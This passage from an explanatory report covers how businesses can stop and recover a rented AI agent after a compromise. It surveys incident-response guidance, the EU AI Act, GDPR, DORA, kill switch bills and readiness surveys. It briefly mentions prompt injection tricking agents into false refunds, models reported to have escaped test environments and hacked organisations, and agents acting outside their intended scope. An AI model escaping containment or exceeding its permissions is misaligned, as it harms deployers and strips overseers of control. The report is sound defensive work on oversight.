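- **Warning of model changes.** It gives two weeks' notice before moving the agent to a new model, and keeps the old one available for a month if the AI developer still offers it.

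The figures are starting points for negotiation. If a small software company has nobody on call at night, a promise to act within 15 minutes would be worth little, and the retailer would do better to insist on its own off switch. If the software company refuses all four, the retailer can still keep the payment credential on its own server, so that it can stop the refunds without waiting for anyone else.

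## What official frameworks and laws ask of deployers

A retailer that cannot get better terms from its vendor can still look to official guidance, which might describe how to stop a rented agent, and to the law, which might oblige the vendor to cooperate. Public bodies and industry groups have published at least six relevant guides since the start of 2025, all voluntary for private businesses. The guides are more useful to companies that run their own agents than to those that rent them.

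### General guides to incident response

NIST SP 800-61r3 (Nelson and colleagues, April 2025) covers every kind of computer system and has no separate procedure for AI agents. For a deployer, its most useful advice is to settle in the contract who does what during a response, since outside companies may carry out part of it. The retailer could therefore agree in advance that the software company will stop the agent on request. The retailer would have to work out for itself what to request, such as revoking the refund credential and freezing the agent's memory.

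General procedures are also hard to apply to AI during recovery. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* explains that engineers normally check a repair by replaying the failure, but an AI model's output can vary even when the input is the same. Suppose a malicious email tricks the retailer's agent into a false refund one time in ten. The software company changes the agent's instructions and sends the email again, and the agent refuses. That proves little, because the agent would have refused nine times in ten before the change. Without any repair, 20 refusals in a row would still occur about 12% of the time, and it takes 44 in a row to bring that chance below 1%. A refund limit that ordinary software enforces needs far fewer tests.

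Two industry guides deal with AI directly. CoSAI's incident response framework gives security teams separate playbooks for different attacks. OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software flaws, published the *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025), which covers generative AI more broadly. These guides can help a responder recognise an attack and decide what to examine. But the retailer depends on the software company for many of the steps, so the playbooks may be more useful to it before it signs a contract, when it can use them to check who would carry out each step and how quickly.

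CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025. The playbook is mainly a guide to sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities with the government and other companies. In the Drift theft, an early report from one customer could have warned hundreds of others, but it would not have shown them how to disconnect Drift.

Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) has written a document for organisations that deploy and operate AI, including their senior managers and incident response teams. The institute says the document outlines why they need to prepare and is not a list of best practices.

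Some of the most practical advice comes from Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services. Saul recommends listing every account, key and token that an AI system uses, then building one decision tree for containment. The tree should show what the business can isolate without interrupting its work, and what it could lose by doing nothing. At the furniture retailer, the first question might be whether money is leaving the business. If it is, staff revoke the payment credential. If someone also seems to be copying orders, staff lock the agent's database account. If they can't tell, they do both. An employee working alone on a Saturday evening could follow such a tree without knowing how OAuth works.

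### Reversibility before efficiency

The Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies wrote the guidance most relevant to businesses that use agents. CISA (2026) announced it on May 1. The agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" over efficiency gains.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends sorting an agent's actions by their likely impact and how easily they can be reversed. A person should approve high-impact actions in advance. The system's designer or operator, rather than the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

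The cost of this caution depends on how widely a business applies it. Suppose the retailer's agent issues 80 refunds a day, and an employee who costs $30 an hour takes a minute to check each one. Checking every refund costs $14,600 a year, slightly more than the $13,120 the retailer lost in the weekend theft, which is hard to justify unless such thefts happen about once a year. Checking only the one refund in five that has no matching record of returned furniture costs $2,920 a year. Nearly all of a thief's refunds would fall into that group, so the smaller check gives most of the protection, provided the thief cannot bypass it.

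The agencies go further and advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that might rule out the retailer's support agent, which reads customers' names, addresses and orders. A business that already depends on such an agent is unlikely to give it up because of this advice, so the agencies' guidance on responding to a compromise matters more to that business.

Some of those passages are more useful to a deployer than others, because the agencies address different parts of the guidance to developers, vendors and operators (their term for organisations that run agents in their work). The advice on rollback is mainly for developers and vendors, who should keep earlier versions so that they can return an agent to known-good behaviour. They should also build in rules that automatically cut an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Vendors and operators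 share the job of writing and testing procedures to detect, contain and recover from a compromise.

For a rented agent, "vendors and operators" are two companies with different interests. Advice addressed to both doesn't settle which of them should revoke the refund credential on a Saturday evening. The agencies describe no procedure for getting a vendor to stop its agent and suggest no time limit for it. The retailer can still cite the guidance when it asks the vendor whether it keeps earlier versions and how a customer can have one restored. Agencies in five countries recommend this feature, so the vendor can hardly call the request unusual.

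The agencies acknowledge that the field is immature. They note that existing lists of AI risks, including OWASP's 2025 list for language models, focus on the models and may not cover attacks that work only on agents.

### Ten practices for "super intelligence"

In October 2026 three US government bodies, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), published more detailed advice. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

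"Super intelligence", or SI, here means AI in general, not the usual sense of a machine far more capable than any person. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the government's preferred term. An executive order of September 29, 2026 told federal agencies to use it without changing the legal definition of AI. The document defines an SI agent as a system that pursues a goal by taking actions on its own, typically through a generative model and software that gives the model tools. The furniture retailer's support agent fits that definition.

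NIST, NSA and CISA wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, rather than for deployers such as the retailer. They add only that the practices may also apply to deployers. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, describes a particular concern with models that are not yet in use or have reduced safeguards. Recent events explain this focus. Johnson reports that over the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations.

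The practices centre on the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the limits its operator has set. A footnote excludes actions that result from prompt injection, because the agencies treat an action directed by an adversary as instructed. If the retailer's agent began refunding the full price of every late delivery, against the retailer's policy, that would probably be a control incident, but it would not be one if hidden text in an email had made the agent issue the refunds. A thief who used the agent's stolen credential would not cause one either, since the agent would have done nothing.

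Excluding hijacks from the new practices is defensible, because they already count as cybersecurity incidents under NIST's existing definition and the guide by Nelson and colleagues covers them. The new practices deal with control incidents, in which an agent goes wrong without an attacker. But the two can look alike at first, so a business with separate procedures for them could waste time choosing between the two. A single procedure for stopping the agent would be simpler, with the classification left until later.

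Several of the practices would help a deployer anyway. The agencies recommend a written policy for responding to defined scenarios, mechanisms to block or terminate an agent's activity rapidly, and a channel for outsiders to report problems. At the retailer, the channel could be an address where customers report odd emails from the support agent, but someone would need to check it at weekends too.

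Before an agent resumes work, the organisation should verify and strengthen the agent's containment. Businesses that reconnected Drift on August 20, 2025 had no way to do this. According to Johnson, the agencies also want senior executives, once they know the risks, to be more involved in deciding whether to pause or restart a project. At a small business, the owner probably makes these decisions already. A large company would need to name a deputy for nights and holidays, or the agent might keep running while staff looked for an executive.

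Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The objection has some merit, because the practices are mainly instructions for the organisation whose agent caused the harm. They do include a channel for reports from affected outsiders, and the eighth practice is to coordinate with affected parties. But a company that finds a stranger's agent in its systems needs different guidance, starting with how to find out whose agent it is and whom to call to have it stopped. A deployer could be in either position. The furniture retailer would be a victim if the software company's agent damaged its order database, and responsible to others if the agent sent phishing emails to customers.

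*CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports on later CISA guidance for government agencies and critical infrastructure that face more AI-driven attacks. Defending a network against an attacker's agent is a different problem from regaining control of a third-party agent that the business itself deployed.

| Guide | Main readers | The closest it comes to explaining how to stop and recover a vendor's agent |
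|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-61r3 (April 2025) | Any organisation | Advises settling the supplier's role in the contract |
| CoSAI's incident response framework | Security teams | Playbooks for particular attacks, most useful to those with access to the platform |
| OWASP's guide (2025) | Security teams | General advice on generative AI incidents |
| CISA's playbook (January 2025) | Companies that develop or use AI | Explains how to share information about an incident |
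| Six-agency guidance (May 2026) | Developers, vendors and operators | Asks vendors to build in rollback and containment, and operators to test their procedures |
| Ten practices (October 2026) | Organisations that train or evaluate agents | Asks for rapid blocking and for checks before an agent resumes work |

### Preserving evidence during a shutdown

Responders need to contain an incident quickly and preserve evidence of it. These aims can conflict when the incident involves an AI agent, because some evidence, such as the text in the model's context window, recent tool results and queued tasks, may exist only while the agent is running. Stopping the platform may erase this evidence, but leaving the agent running so that investigators can watch it gives an attacker more time.

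The harm from waiting depends on what the attacker is taking. If the software company needs half an hour to copy the agent's session, a thief collecting $320 an hour in refunds gets another $160, while one copying 200 orders a minute gets another 6,000. The retailer might accept the $160 loss to find out how the attack worked, but it should not let the thief copy the orders.

NIST's 2012 guide listed preserving evidence among the factors in choosing how to contain an incident, along with the potential damage and the need to keep services available. It warned that letting an attack continue to study it is dangerous, because the attacker may reach other systems and the organisation may be liable for the harm. The 2025 guide lists containment and preserving evidence as separate goals, so each organisation has to decide how to balance them.

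The October 2026 practices list collecting evidence fifth and shutting down unwanted activity sixth, but a business that is losing data should not treat the numbering as an order of events. Both belong to the "respond" stage, and organisations should apply the practices throughout an incident and build ways to block an agent rapidly. Hale's summary puts "then" between the two, which makes it sound as though evidence must come first.

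The six agencies advise organisations to collect evidence before anything goes wrong, which mostly avoids the conflict between stopping an agent quickly and preserving evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends comprehensive logs that agents cannot write to, and human review of any request to delete them. If such a log already holds every prompt, tool call and change to memory, a responder can stop the agent at once and lose little evidence. The agencies admit that this is difficult, because agents produce long, repetitive records in which important events are hard to find.

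The furniture retailer could reduce the conflict further by acting in this order:

1. **Withdraw the credentials.** Revoking the payment credential and locking the agent's database account stops most of the harm and should leave the agent's memory and logs intact. A screenshot of the agent's permissions takes a few seconds and preserves what deleting the grant might erase.
2. **Isolate the agent.** The retailer closes both chat and email without deleting anything.
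3. **Copy the evidence.** The software company preserves the session, memory, task queue and logs.
4. **Clean up.** Someone checks that the copy is complete and readable before anyone clears the memory or cancels unfinished tasks.

If the only off switch destroys the session, the retailer should still use it while data is leaving. The retailer can often reconstruct some of what happened from its own database and the payment company's records.

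### Deployers' duties under the EU AI Act

Laws impose firmer duties than guidance, but many apply only to certain uses or industries. Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets out what deployers must do when they use high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or help run critical infrastructure. An agent that answers questions about furniture and issues refunds would not normally be high-risk, so the Act's main requirement for it is that customers know they are dealing with AI.

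Suppose the retailer also rents an agent that sorts job applications. Article 26 would require it to:

- give the job of overseeing the agent to people with the necessary training and authority
- monitor the agent according to the vendor's instructions
- suspend its use, and inform the vendor and the authorities without undue delay, if following those instructions might endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights
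- report any serious incident immediately, to the vendor first and then to the authorities
- keep the agent's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them, unless other laws provide otherwise

The retailer has the duty to suspend, so it cannot wait for the vendor to agree. Breaking these rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The Act also comes closer than any of the voluntary guides to requiring vendors to supply an off switch. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure, and to override or reverse its output. An overseer can reverse a ranking of job applicants, but not a rejection email that an applicant has already read. Article 14 sets no maximum time for the halt, and a halted agent may still hold valid credentials for other systems.

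The six-month rule for logs is a sensible minimum even for businesses it doesn't cover. For example, a customer with six months of logs could have searched back to the first report of EchoLeak. Vendors of high-risk systems must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, but a deployer may need a clause in its contract to read them.

The Act's rules for most high-risk uses were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Under the agreed dates, a retailer that rents a recruitment agent now has about a year to find out how to stop the agent and who is allowed to do so.

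### Reporting leaks of personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already applies to ordinary support agents. If the furniture retailer sells to people in the EU, it is normally the controller, the organisation that decides how and why to use customers' data. The software company is a processor, which handles the data on the retailer's behalf. The retailer must report a leak to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to customers is high, the retailer must also tell them without undue delay.

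The law defines a breach as a security failure that leads to harm to personal data, such as loss or unauthorised disclosure. A prompt injection that makes an agent send customers' addresses to a stranger would probably qualify, even if nobody broke into a server, but twenty false refunds with no data leak probably would not.

Regulators generally treat a controller as aware once it is reasonably certain that someone has compromised personal data, which may not happen until its processor reports the problem. In the earlier example of slow notices, the AI developer discovered a theft of addresses on Monday at nine, and the retailer heard about it on Saturday at nine. The retailer would then have until the following Tuesday at nine, eight days after the discovery. Processors must legally notify controllers without undue delay, so a vendor that deliberately waits out a long contractual deadline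 may be breaking the law. But the GDPR sets no limit in hours for processors, so the retailer still has good reason to put one in the contract.

Reporting should not delay containment. The retailer can tell the authority what it knows before finishing its investigation and add details later. It must also keep a record of every breach, including those too minor to report.

In the United States, each state has its own breach notification law, and many cover a narrower range of data, such as a name together with a bank account or Social Security number. A leak of names, delivery addresses and furniture orders might therefore require a report in France but not in much of the US.

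Privacy law also limits how long a business may keep logs, because they often contain personal data. Under the GDPR, a business may keep such data only as long as necessary. A fixed period with a stated reason, such as six months for investigating attacks, is easier to defend than keeping everything indefinitely. When the retailer suspects a hijack, it should pause the automatic deletion of the relevant logs, or it may lose them during the investigation.

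### Contract terms for financial firms

Financial firms in the EU must obtain some of the contractual promises that the furniture retailer can only request. Since January 17, 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has prescribed terms for the contracts that banks, insurers, payment companies and many other financial firms have with technology suppliers. If a bank rents a support agent, the supplier must agree to help with any incident involving its service, either free or at a price set in advance. The contract must also let the bank recover its data in an accessible format if the service ends or the supplier becomes insolvent.

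DORA requires more when the service supports a critical or important function. The supplier must then accept precise performance targets, report developments that could materially affect the service, and maintain and test contingency plans. The bank also gets extensive rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and an exit plan with a transition period for moving to another provider. An agent that moves money might support such a function, but one that tells customers a branch's opening hours probably doesn't.

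None of these terms specifically gives the bank a right to have an agent stopped. The bank could write one into the performance targets, for example by requiring the supplier to disable the agent within 15 minutes of a call. It could also list credential theft among the developments that the supplier must report. DORA makes both requests easier to negotiate because the supplier has to agree to targets and reporting anyway. A software company that already serves banks may be willing to offer similar terms to a furniture retailer.

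A financial firm must notify its regulator within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. To classify the incident, the firm needs to know details such as how many customers it affected and whether data was lost. If the agent is rented, the vendor may have the only logs containing this information, so a promise to provide them "within a reasonable time" would do little to help the firm meet these deadlines.

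| Law | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Vendor to deployer, when it handles personal data on the deployer's behalf | Without undue delay after becoming aware |
| GDPR | Deployer to the data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible |
| GDPR | Deployer to customers at high risk | Without undue delay |
| DORA, first notice | Financial firm to its regulator | Four hours after classifying the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware |
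| DORA, second report | Financial firm to its regulator | 72 hours after the first notice |
| DORA, final report | Financial firm to its regulator | One month after the second report |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems only | Deployer to the vendor, then to the authorities | Immediately after identifying a serious incident |

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A deployer may also owe money for what its agent tells people. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Its reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought tickets and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the discount.

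In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its website chatbot. The tribunal held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It also found that customers did not have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and tribunal fees, for a total of $812.02.

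The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned an error, not an attack. If a hijacker made the furniture retailer's agent promise every customer a sofa at half price, a court might decide differently. But the tribunal based its decision on whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. By that test, a retailer that closed the chat within minutes would have a better defence than one that ignored complaints all weekend.

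Restoring Friday's version of the agent also would not undo such a promise. A customer who had relied on the promise might still be entitled to compensation. The retailer would have to pay it first and then try to recover the money from the software company, subject to the cap in the contract. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and a business that had deleted its own logs of a conversation would find it hard to dispute a customer's version.

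### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some companies to be able to shut down their AI systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. It was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. A separate bill from Senator John Kennedy, the AI Emergency Button Act, failed to advance in September when Kennedy sought unanimous consent, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

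Lieu and Moran's bill covers only systems whose training cost more than $100 million in computing. An operator that offers such a system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill would almost certainly not cover the furniture retailer or its software company, but it might cover the AI developer behind them.

A July draft of Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require a covered company to be able to stop its model from running, cut off users' access, and suspend a single account, user or pattern of use that posed a risk. Such targeted suspensions could help a deployer. If an attacker hijacked a florist's agent, the AI developer would have the technical means to stop that agent alone, provided it could distinguish the florist's traffic from that of other shops. But the developer or the Secretary of Homeland Security would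 decide which accounts posed a risk, and the draft gives the florist no right to demand a suspension.

Under the House bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown in certain emergencies. One is a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). Like the October practices, this definition seems a poor fit for some hijacks, and false refunds at one shop would be unlikely to justify a federal order. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident. Fines could reach $2 million a day for lacking the required controls and $20 million a day for defying an order (Roll Call, 2026, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*).

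The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by an agent built on OpenAI's models. OpenAI disclosed the break-in days before the bill, and Broadband Breakfast points out that it began during an internal test.

A shutdown order is another way most deployers could lose a service without warning. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. Roll Call reports that Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the restriction later that month. A shop whose agent relied on one of those models would have needed a substitute model or enough staff to answer customers.

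## Surveys and exercises on readiness

Even if a law requires an off switch, a business needs staff who know how to use it. The broadest evidence on whether they do comes from surveys in which security staff, auditors and executives describe their own employers. Nobody checks the answers, and most of the surveys' sponsors sell security products or training. Exercises in which teams deal with a staged incident could provide stronger evidence, but few organisations have published the results of any.

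### Who knows how fast an AI system would stop

Between February 6 and 22, 2026, the professional association ISACA (2026) asked 681 people in Europe who work in IT audit, security and privacy how fast their employer could stop an AI system after a security incident. Of these, 59% did not know and 21% said within half an hour. Of the more than 3,400 people who responded worldwide, 56% did not know, 32% said within an hour and 7% said it would take longer (ISACA, 2026).

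An organisation may have a fast off switch that the employee answering ISACA's survey has never heard of, since an auditor or privacy officer, for example, might have no reason to learn where it is. ISACA's European announcement therefore doesn't justify its suggestion that most organisations might let a compromised system run for more than half an hour. Worldwide, about 82% of the respondents who did give a time chose an hour or less, but they probably work for better-prepared organisations, so their answers can't be generalised to the rest.

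It is still a problem if the person likely to discover an attack doesn't know who can stop it. At the furniture retailer, the bookkeeper noticed the weekend theft. If the bookkeeper then spends an hour finding out who can revoke the payment credential, the thief collects another $320.

Another of ISACA's questions is more useful because auditors are well placed to know whether a process is documented and regularly tested. Only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly, according to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* (2026). Another 39% did not know whether a documented process existed, according to ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026). The remaining 49% must have had either no documented process or one that they did not test regularly.

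Neither question separates third-party agents from other AI systems. Someone who answers "half an hour" may be thinking of blocking staff from a writing assistant, which is much easier than revoking a support agent's credentials for a database and a payment company. ISACA also has a commercial interest because it sells courses and credentials in AI audit and security, though this interest is less direct than that of a company selling tools to shut agents down.

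### From "not very confident" to "cannot"

The market research company IDC has published much starker figures. According to its post *The Audit Trail That Doesn't Exist* (2026), 60% of security leaders lack basic controls for containing agents, and 35% cannot shut down a rogue agent once it is deployed. IDC's director of content marketing wrote the post, which doesn't give the sample size, the survey dates or the question asked, so it is unclear whether the 35% had tried to stop an agent and failed, had no off switch, or only doubted that theirs would work.

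WRITER, which sells AI agents to businesses, has described its survey findings on stopping rogue agents in three different ways. It surveyed 1,200 senior executives and 1,200 employees between December 17, 2025 and January 25, 2026, according to Workplace Intelligence's *Case Study*. WRITER's press release reported that 35% of executives "aren't very confident" they could "pull the plug" on a rogue agent that was harming the company. Its *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) also gave a figure of 35%, but for executives who "couldn't immediately" do so. The survey's web page (WRITER, 2026) put the share of executives who "can't stop" a rogue agent at 23%.

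An executive who has never tried the off switch has good reason to be less than very confident in it, even if it works perfectly. The 23% may come from a separate question or from a stricter grouping of the same answers. IDC's 35% matches WRITER's, perhaps by coincidence, and the two should not be treated as independent confirmation until IDC's question is known.

Some organisations counted as lacking a kill switch may also be able to turn an agent off. Kiteworks, which sells software for exchanging sensitive data, surveyed 459 security, compliance and technology professionals in the second quarter of 2026 for its *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026). The report gives the share with a kill switch as 30% in some places and 21% in others. It defines the 30% as organisations with a formal, documented ability to terminate an agent on demand. A retailer with an off switch on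 a settings page but no written procedure might therefore count as lacking one.

Kiteworks concluded that the gap had widened since its previous survey, in which 40% of 225 respondents had a kill switch. It seems more likely that the respondents or the wording changed than that many businesses removed their kill switches within a few months. Kiteworks admits that two other results are logically inconsistent, since 33% of organisations said they sent AI access logs to a central system but only 29% said they generated any.

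These answers call for different remedies, as the furniture retailer's case shows.

| Answer | What might be true at the retailer | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | The administrator can revoke the credential in five minutes, but the bookkeeper has never heard of it | Tell the staff whom to call |
| "Not very confident" | Staff know where the off switch is but have never used it | Try it on a quiet morning |
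| "No formal kill switch" | The off switch works, but nobody has written down the steps | Write a one-page procedure |
| "Cannot" | Only the software company can stop the agent, and nobody there answers at weekends | Hold the payment credential at the retailer |

### Why incident rates range from 47% to 98%

The surveys differ even more on how often agents cause trouble. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), with Token Security, found that 65% of respondents had experienced an agent-related incident in the past year. An earlier survey with Zenity, described in the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), found that 47% had had a security incident. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) reports 98%, from a study supported by Rubrik. Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm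 working for Cequence Security, found that agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of companies, according to IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope*.

| Survey and sponsor | What the sponsor sells | Respondents | When | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | Security and governance for AI agents | 445 IT and security professionals | September and November 2025 | A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |
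| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | Controls on agents' identities and access | 418 IT and security professionals | January 2026 | An agent-related incident in the past 12 months | 65% |
| Enterprise Management Associates for Cequence | Security software | 202 IT and security leaders | Published in August | An agent acting outside its intended scope | 65% |
| Economist Enterprise with Rubrik | Data recovery and tools that undo agents' mistakes | 804 senior managers at large companies | December 2025 to January 2026 | A "disruptive" agent-related incident at any time so far | 98% |

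All of these figures could be accurate, because they count different events. An agent that opens the wrong folder has acted outside its scope, but many businesses wouldn't call that a security incident. In the Cequence survey, only 29.2% of the companies whose agents had acted outside their scope reported a measurable impact, which is about 19% of all respondents. In the Token survey, no respondent said there had been no material business impact. The two figures of 65% therefore describe very different amounts of harm. Economist Enterprise's announcement does not define "disruptive", which could cover anything from a few hours of wrong answers to a lost database.

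The same survey result can also be described in very different ways. In the Zenity survey, 53% of organisations said their agents exceeded their permissions occasionally or sometimes, and only 8% said this never happened. Zenity's chief executive said such violations were routine at nine in ten organisations, which counts nearly every organisation that did not answer "never" as having a routine problem.

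The respondents also differed. Everyone in the Economist Enterprise survey worked at a company with at least $500 million in annual revenue and agents already in use. The Cequence survey included companies that were still evaluating agents, and the Cloud Security Alliance surveyed organisations of various sizes. A large company probably runs more agents, which alone could explain much of the gap. If each agent independently had a one-in-ten chance of causing an incident in a given year, a business with ten agents would have a 65% chance of at least one incident, and one with 37 agents would have a 98% chance.

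Asking about a longer period also raises the rate. The risk adviser Kroll found that 76% of businesses had experienced a security incident involving AI applications or models in the past two years. If the risk was the same in both years and the incidents were independent, that would be about 51% a year. Some surveys also count suspected incidents. The security company Proofpoint (2026) surveyed more than 1,400 security professionals in 12 countries and found that 42% had experienced a "suspicious or confirmed" AI-related incident.

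The sponsors influence the results mainly through the choice of questions. Token Security and Zenity each paid for a survey and helped write its questions, although the Cloud Security Alliance's analysts interpreted the data. Token sells tools for finding and controlling agents, and its announcement leads with the 82% of organisations that had discovered unknown agents. Rubrik sells tools for undoing agents' mistakes, and its survey found that few businesses could do this reliably. Both problems may be real, but neither Token nor Rubrik had much reason to publicise a survey that found customers well prepared.

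Mistakes in reporting can inflate a rate further. One summary box in the Kiteworks report states that 80% of organisations had an AI-related security incident, but the report explains elsewhere that this figure includes ordinary security incidents. Kiteworks found that 64% of the sample had deployed AI, and that 64% of those organisations had AI-specific incidents. That comes to about 41% of the whole sample, not counting any incidents at organisations that had not deployed AI.

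### Response times and recovery, as businesses describe them

Some of the same surveys covered response times. In the Zenity survey, 58% of respondents said detection and response took five hours or longer, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026). SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* reports that 32.2% of respondents in the Cequence survey said they could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while nearly 55% would need hours and manual steps. Another 8% would find the problem at a scheduled review, and 4% only after it had done measurable harm.

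Both questions combine the time to detect an incident with the time to contain it. The furniture retailer took 39 hours to notice the weekend theft and two more to stop it, so it would answer "five hours or longer". That answer doesn't show whether the retailer needs to speed up detection or containment. Respondents can also report only incidents they know about. A business whose agent is leaking data unnoticed, as happened to Drift's customers for 12 days, would leave that incident out and might honestly report a fast response.

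Economist Enterprise found that 95% of companies had targets for how quickly to recover, but nearly half of those targets were informal or loosely defined. Only 30% had robust, fully tested ways to roll back harmful actions by agents, and 43% said their recovery processes did not cover all agents or types of incident. The respondents were vice-presidents or more senior, who may know about the targets but not whether anyone has tested a restore. Some may also have been thinking of restoring an agent's settings or files, which a business can test without being able to recover a refund the agent issued.

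Respondents' confidence in their own controls may be a poor guide to their readiness. In the Token survey, 68% of organisations were highly confident that they could see all their agents, yet 82% had discovered at least one unknown agent in the past year. If everyone answered both questions, at least half of the sample were highly confident and had also discovered an unknown agent. Some may have become confident because they had just found the missing agents. Others may still have agents they don't know about, which nobody would think to switch off.

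A written plan doesn't guarantee confidence either. Sygnia's *73% of CISOs Unprepared for the Next Big Cyber Attack* (2026) describes a survey of more than 600 senior security decision-makers. Although 99% of their organisations had a formal response plan, 73% of respondents said they would not be fully ready for a significant attack the next day, and 90% expected difficulty coordinating the people involved. The survey covered cyberattacks in general and didn't measure readiness to stop an AI agent, but a third-party agent adds at least one more company to coordinate with.

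"Fully ready" is also a demanding standard that a sensible security chief might never claim to meet. Sygnia sells incident response services, so it benefits when many respondents doubt their readiness. Similarly, only a third of Proofpoint's respondents said they were fully prepared to investigate an incident involving AI or agents, but many of the others may be partly prepared.

These survey findings probably apply more to large companies than to the furniture retailer. In Kiteworks' sample, 92% of respondents worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. A small retailer may have nobody on call at weekends, but it has fewer agents to find and fewer managers to consult before stopping one.

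### How much practice businesses have had

Few organisations seem to practise incident response with their vendors. Kiteworks' *Data Security and Compliance Risk Forecast Report* (2025), based on the earlier survey of 225 people, found that 89% of organisations had never practised it with their partners. Kiteworks' 2026 report calls these "AI vendor partners", which is narrower than the original wording. If the 89% figure holds for AI vendors, most deployers will first work with their vendor's emergency staff during a real attack.

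The 2026 survey found that organisations had more practice at cutting off access. Only 19% had never tested their ability to revoke a third party's access, though that access may not involve AI. Many of the others had tested it during real incidents. In the Middle East and Africa, 50% of organisations had done so, compared with 35% in North America, according to Kiteworks' executive summary. A real incident is an expensive test, and it may test only the connection the attacker used.

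Among organisations with AI in production, 23% had never tested their ability to terminate an agent. The other 77% cannot all have tested a formal kill switch, because at most about 47% of organisations with AI in production had one. That upper limit assumes that every kill switch in the survey belonged to such an organisation.

### From tabletop exercises to timed drills

In 2024, CISA held two tabletop exercises in which participants talked through a fictional AI security incident. The first, in June, brought together more than 50 specialists from government and industry for four hours. The second, in September, focused on financial services. The exercises helped CISA write its playbook on sharing information, but a discussion cannot show how long a real credential keeps working after someone decides to revoke it.

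Simulations provide better evidence than survey answers because participants have to act and observers can see whether they make the right decisions. SimSpace's *The State of Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) describes exercises in which security teams and their AI agents face realistic attacks in a controlled environment. SimSpace, which sells such training, scores them on the proportion of attack activity that they correctly detect, investigate and act on. But the AI agents in these exercises help the defenders, and the score doesn't measure how quickly a team could stop a third-party agent that an attacker had hijacked.

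No published exercise appears to have timed a business shutting down a third-party agent, though some businesses may well have done this privately. If ISACA's figure of 12% is right, about 400 of its respondents work for organisations that regularly test a shutdown process. Even a few dozen measured shutdown times from these organisations would be better evidence of readiness than another poll about confidence.

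The furniture retailer could run such a drill in an evening. It would agree on a date with the software company, create a test customer and have the agent issue that customer a few one-dollar refunds without a matching return. The employee on duty would know that a drill was due that month but not when. A colleague would note the time of each step:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19:00 | The first false refund goes out |
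| 20:10 | The employee notices it |
| 20:45 | The employee reaches someone who may stop the agent |
| 20:50 | The agent stops answering chat and email |
| 21:20 | The payment company and the order database reject the agent's credentials |

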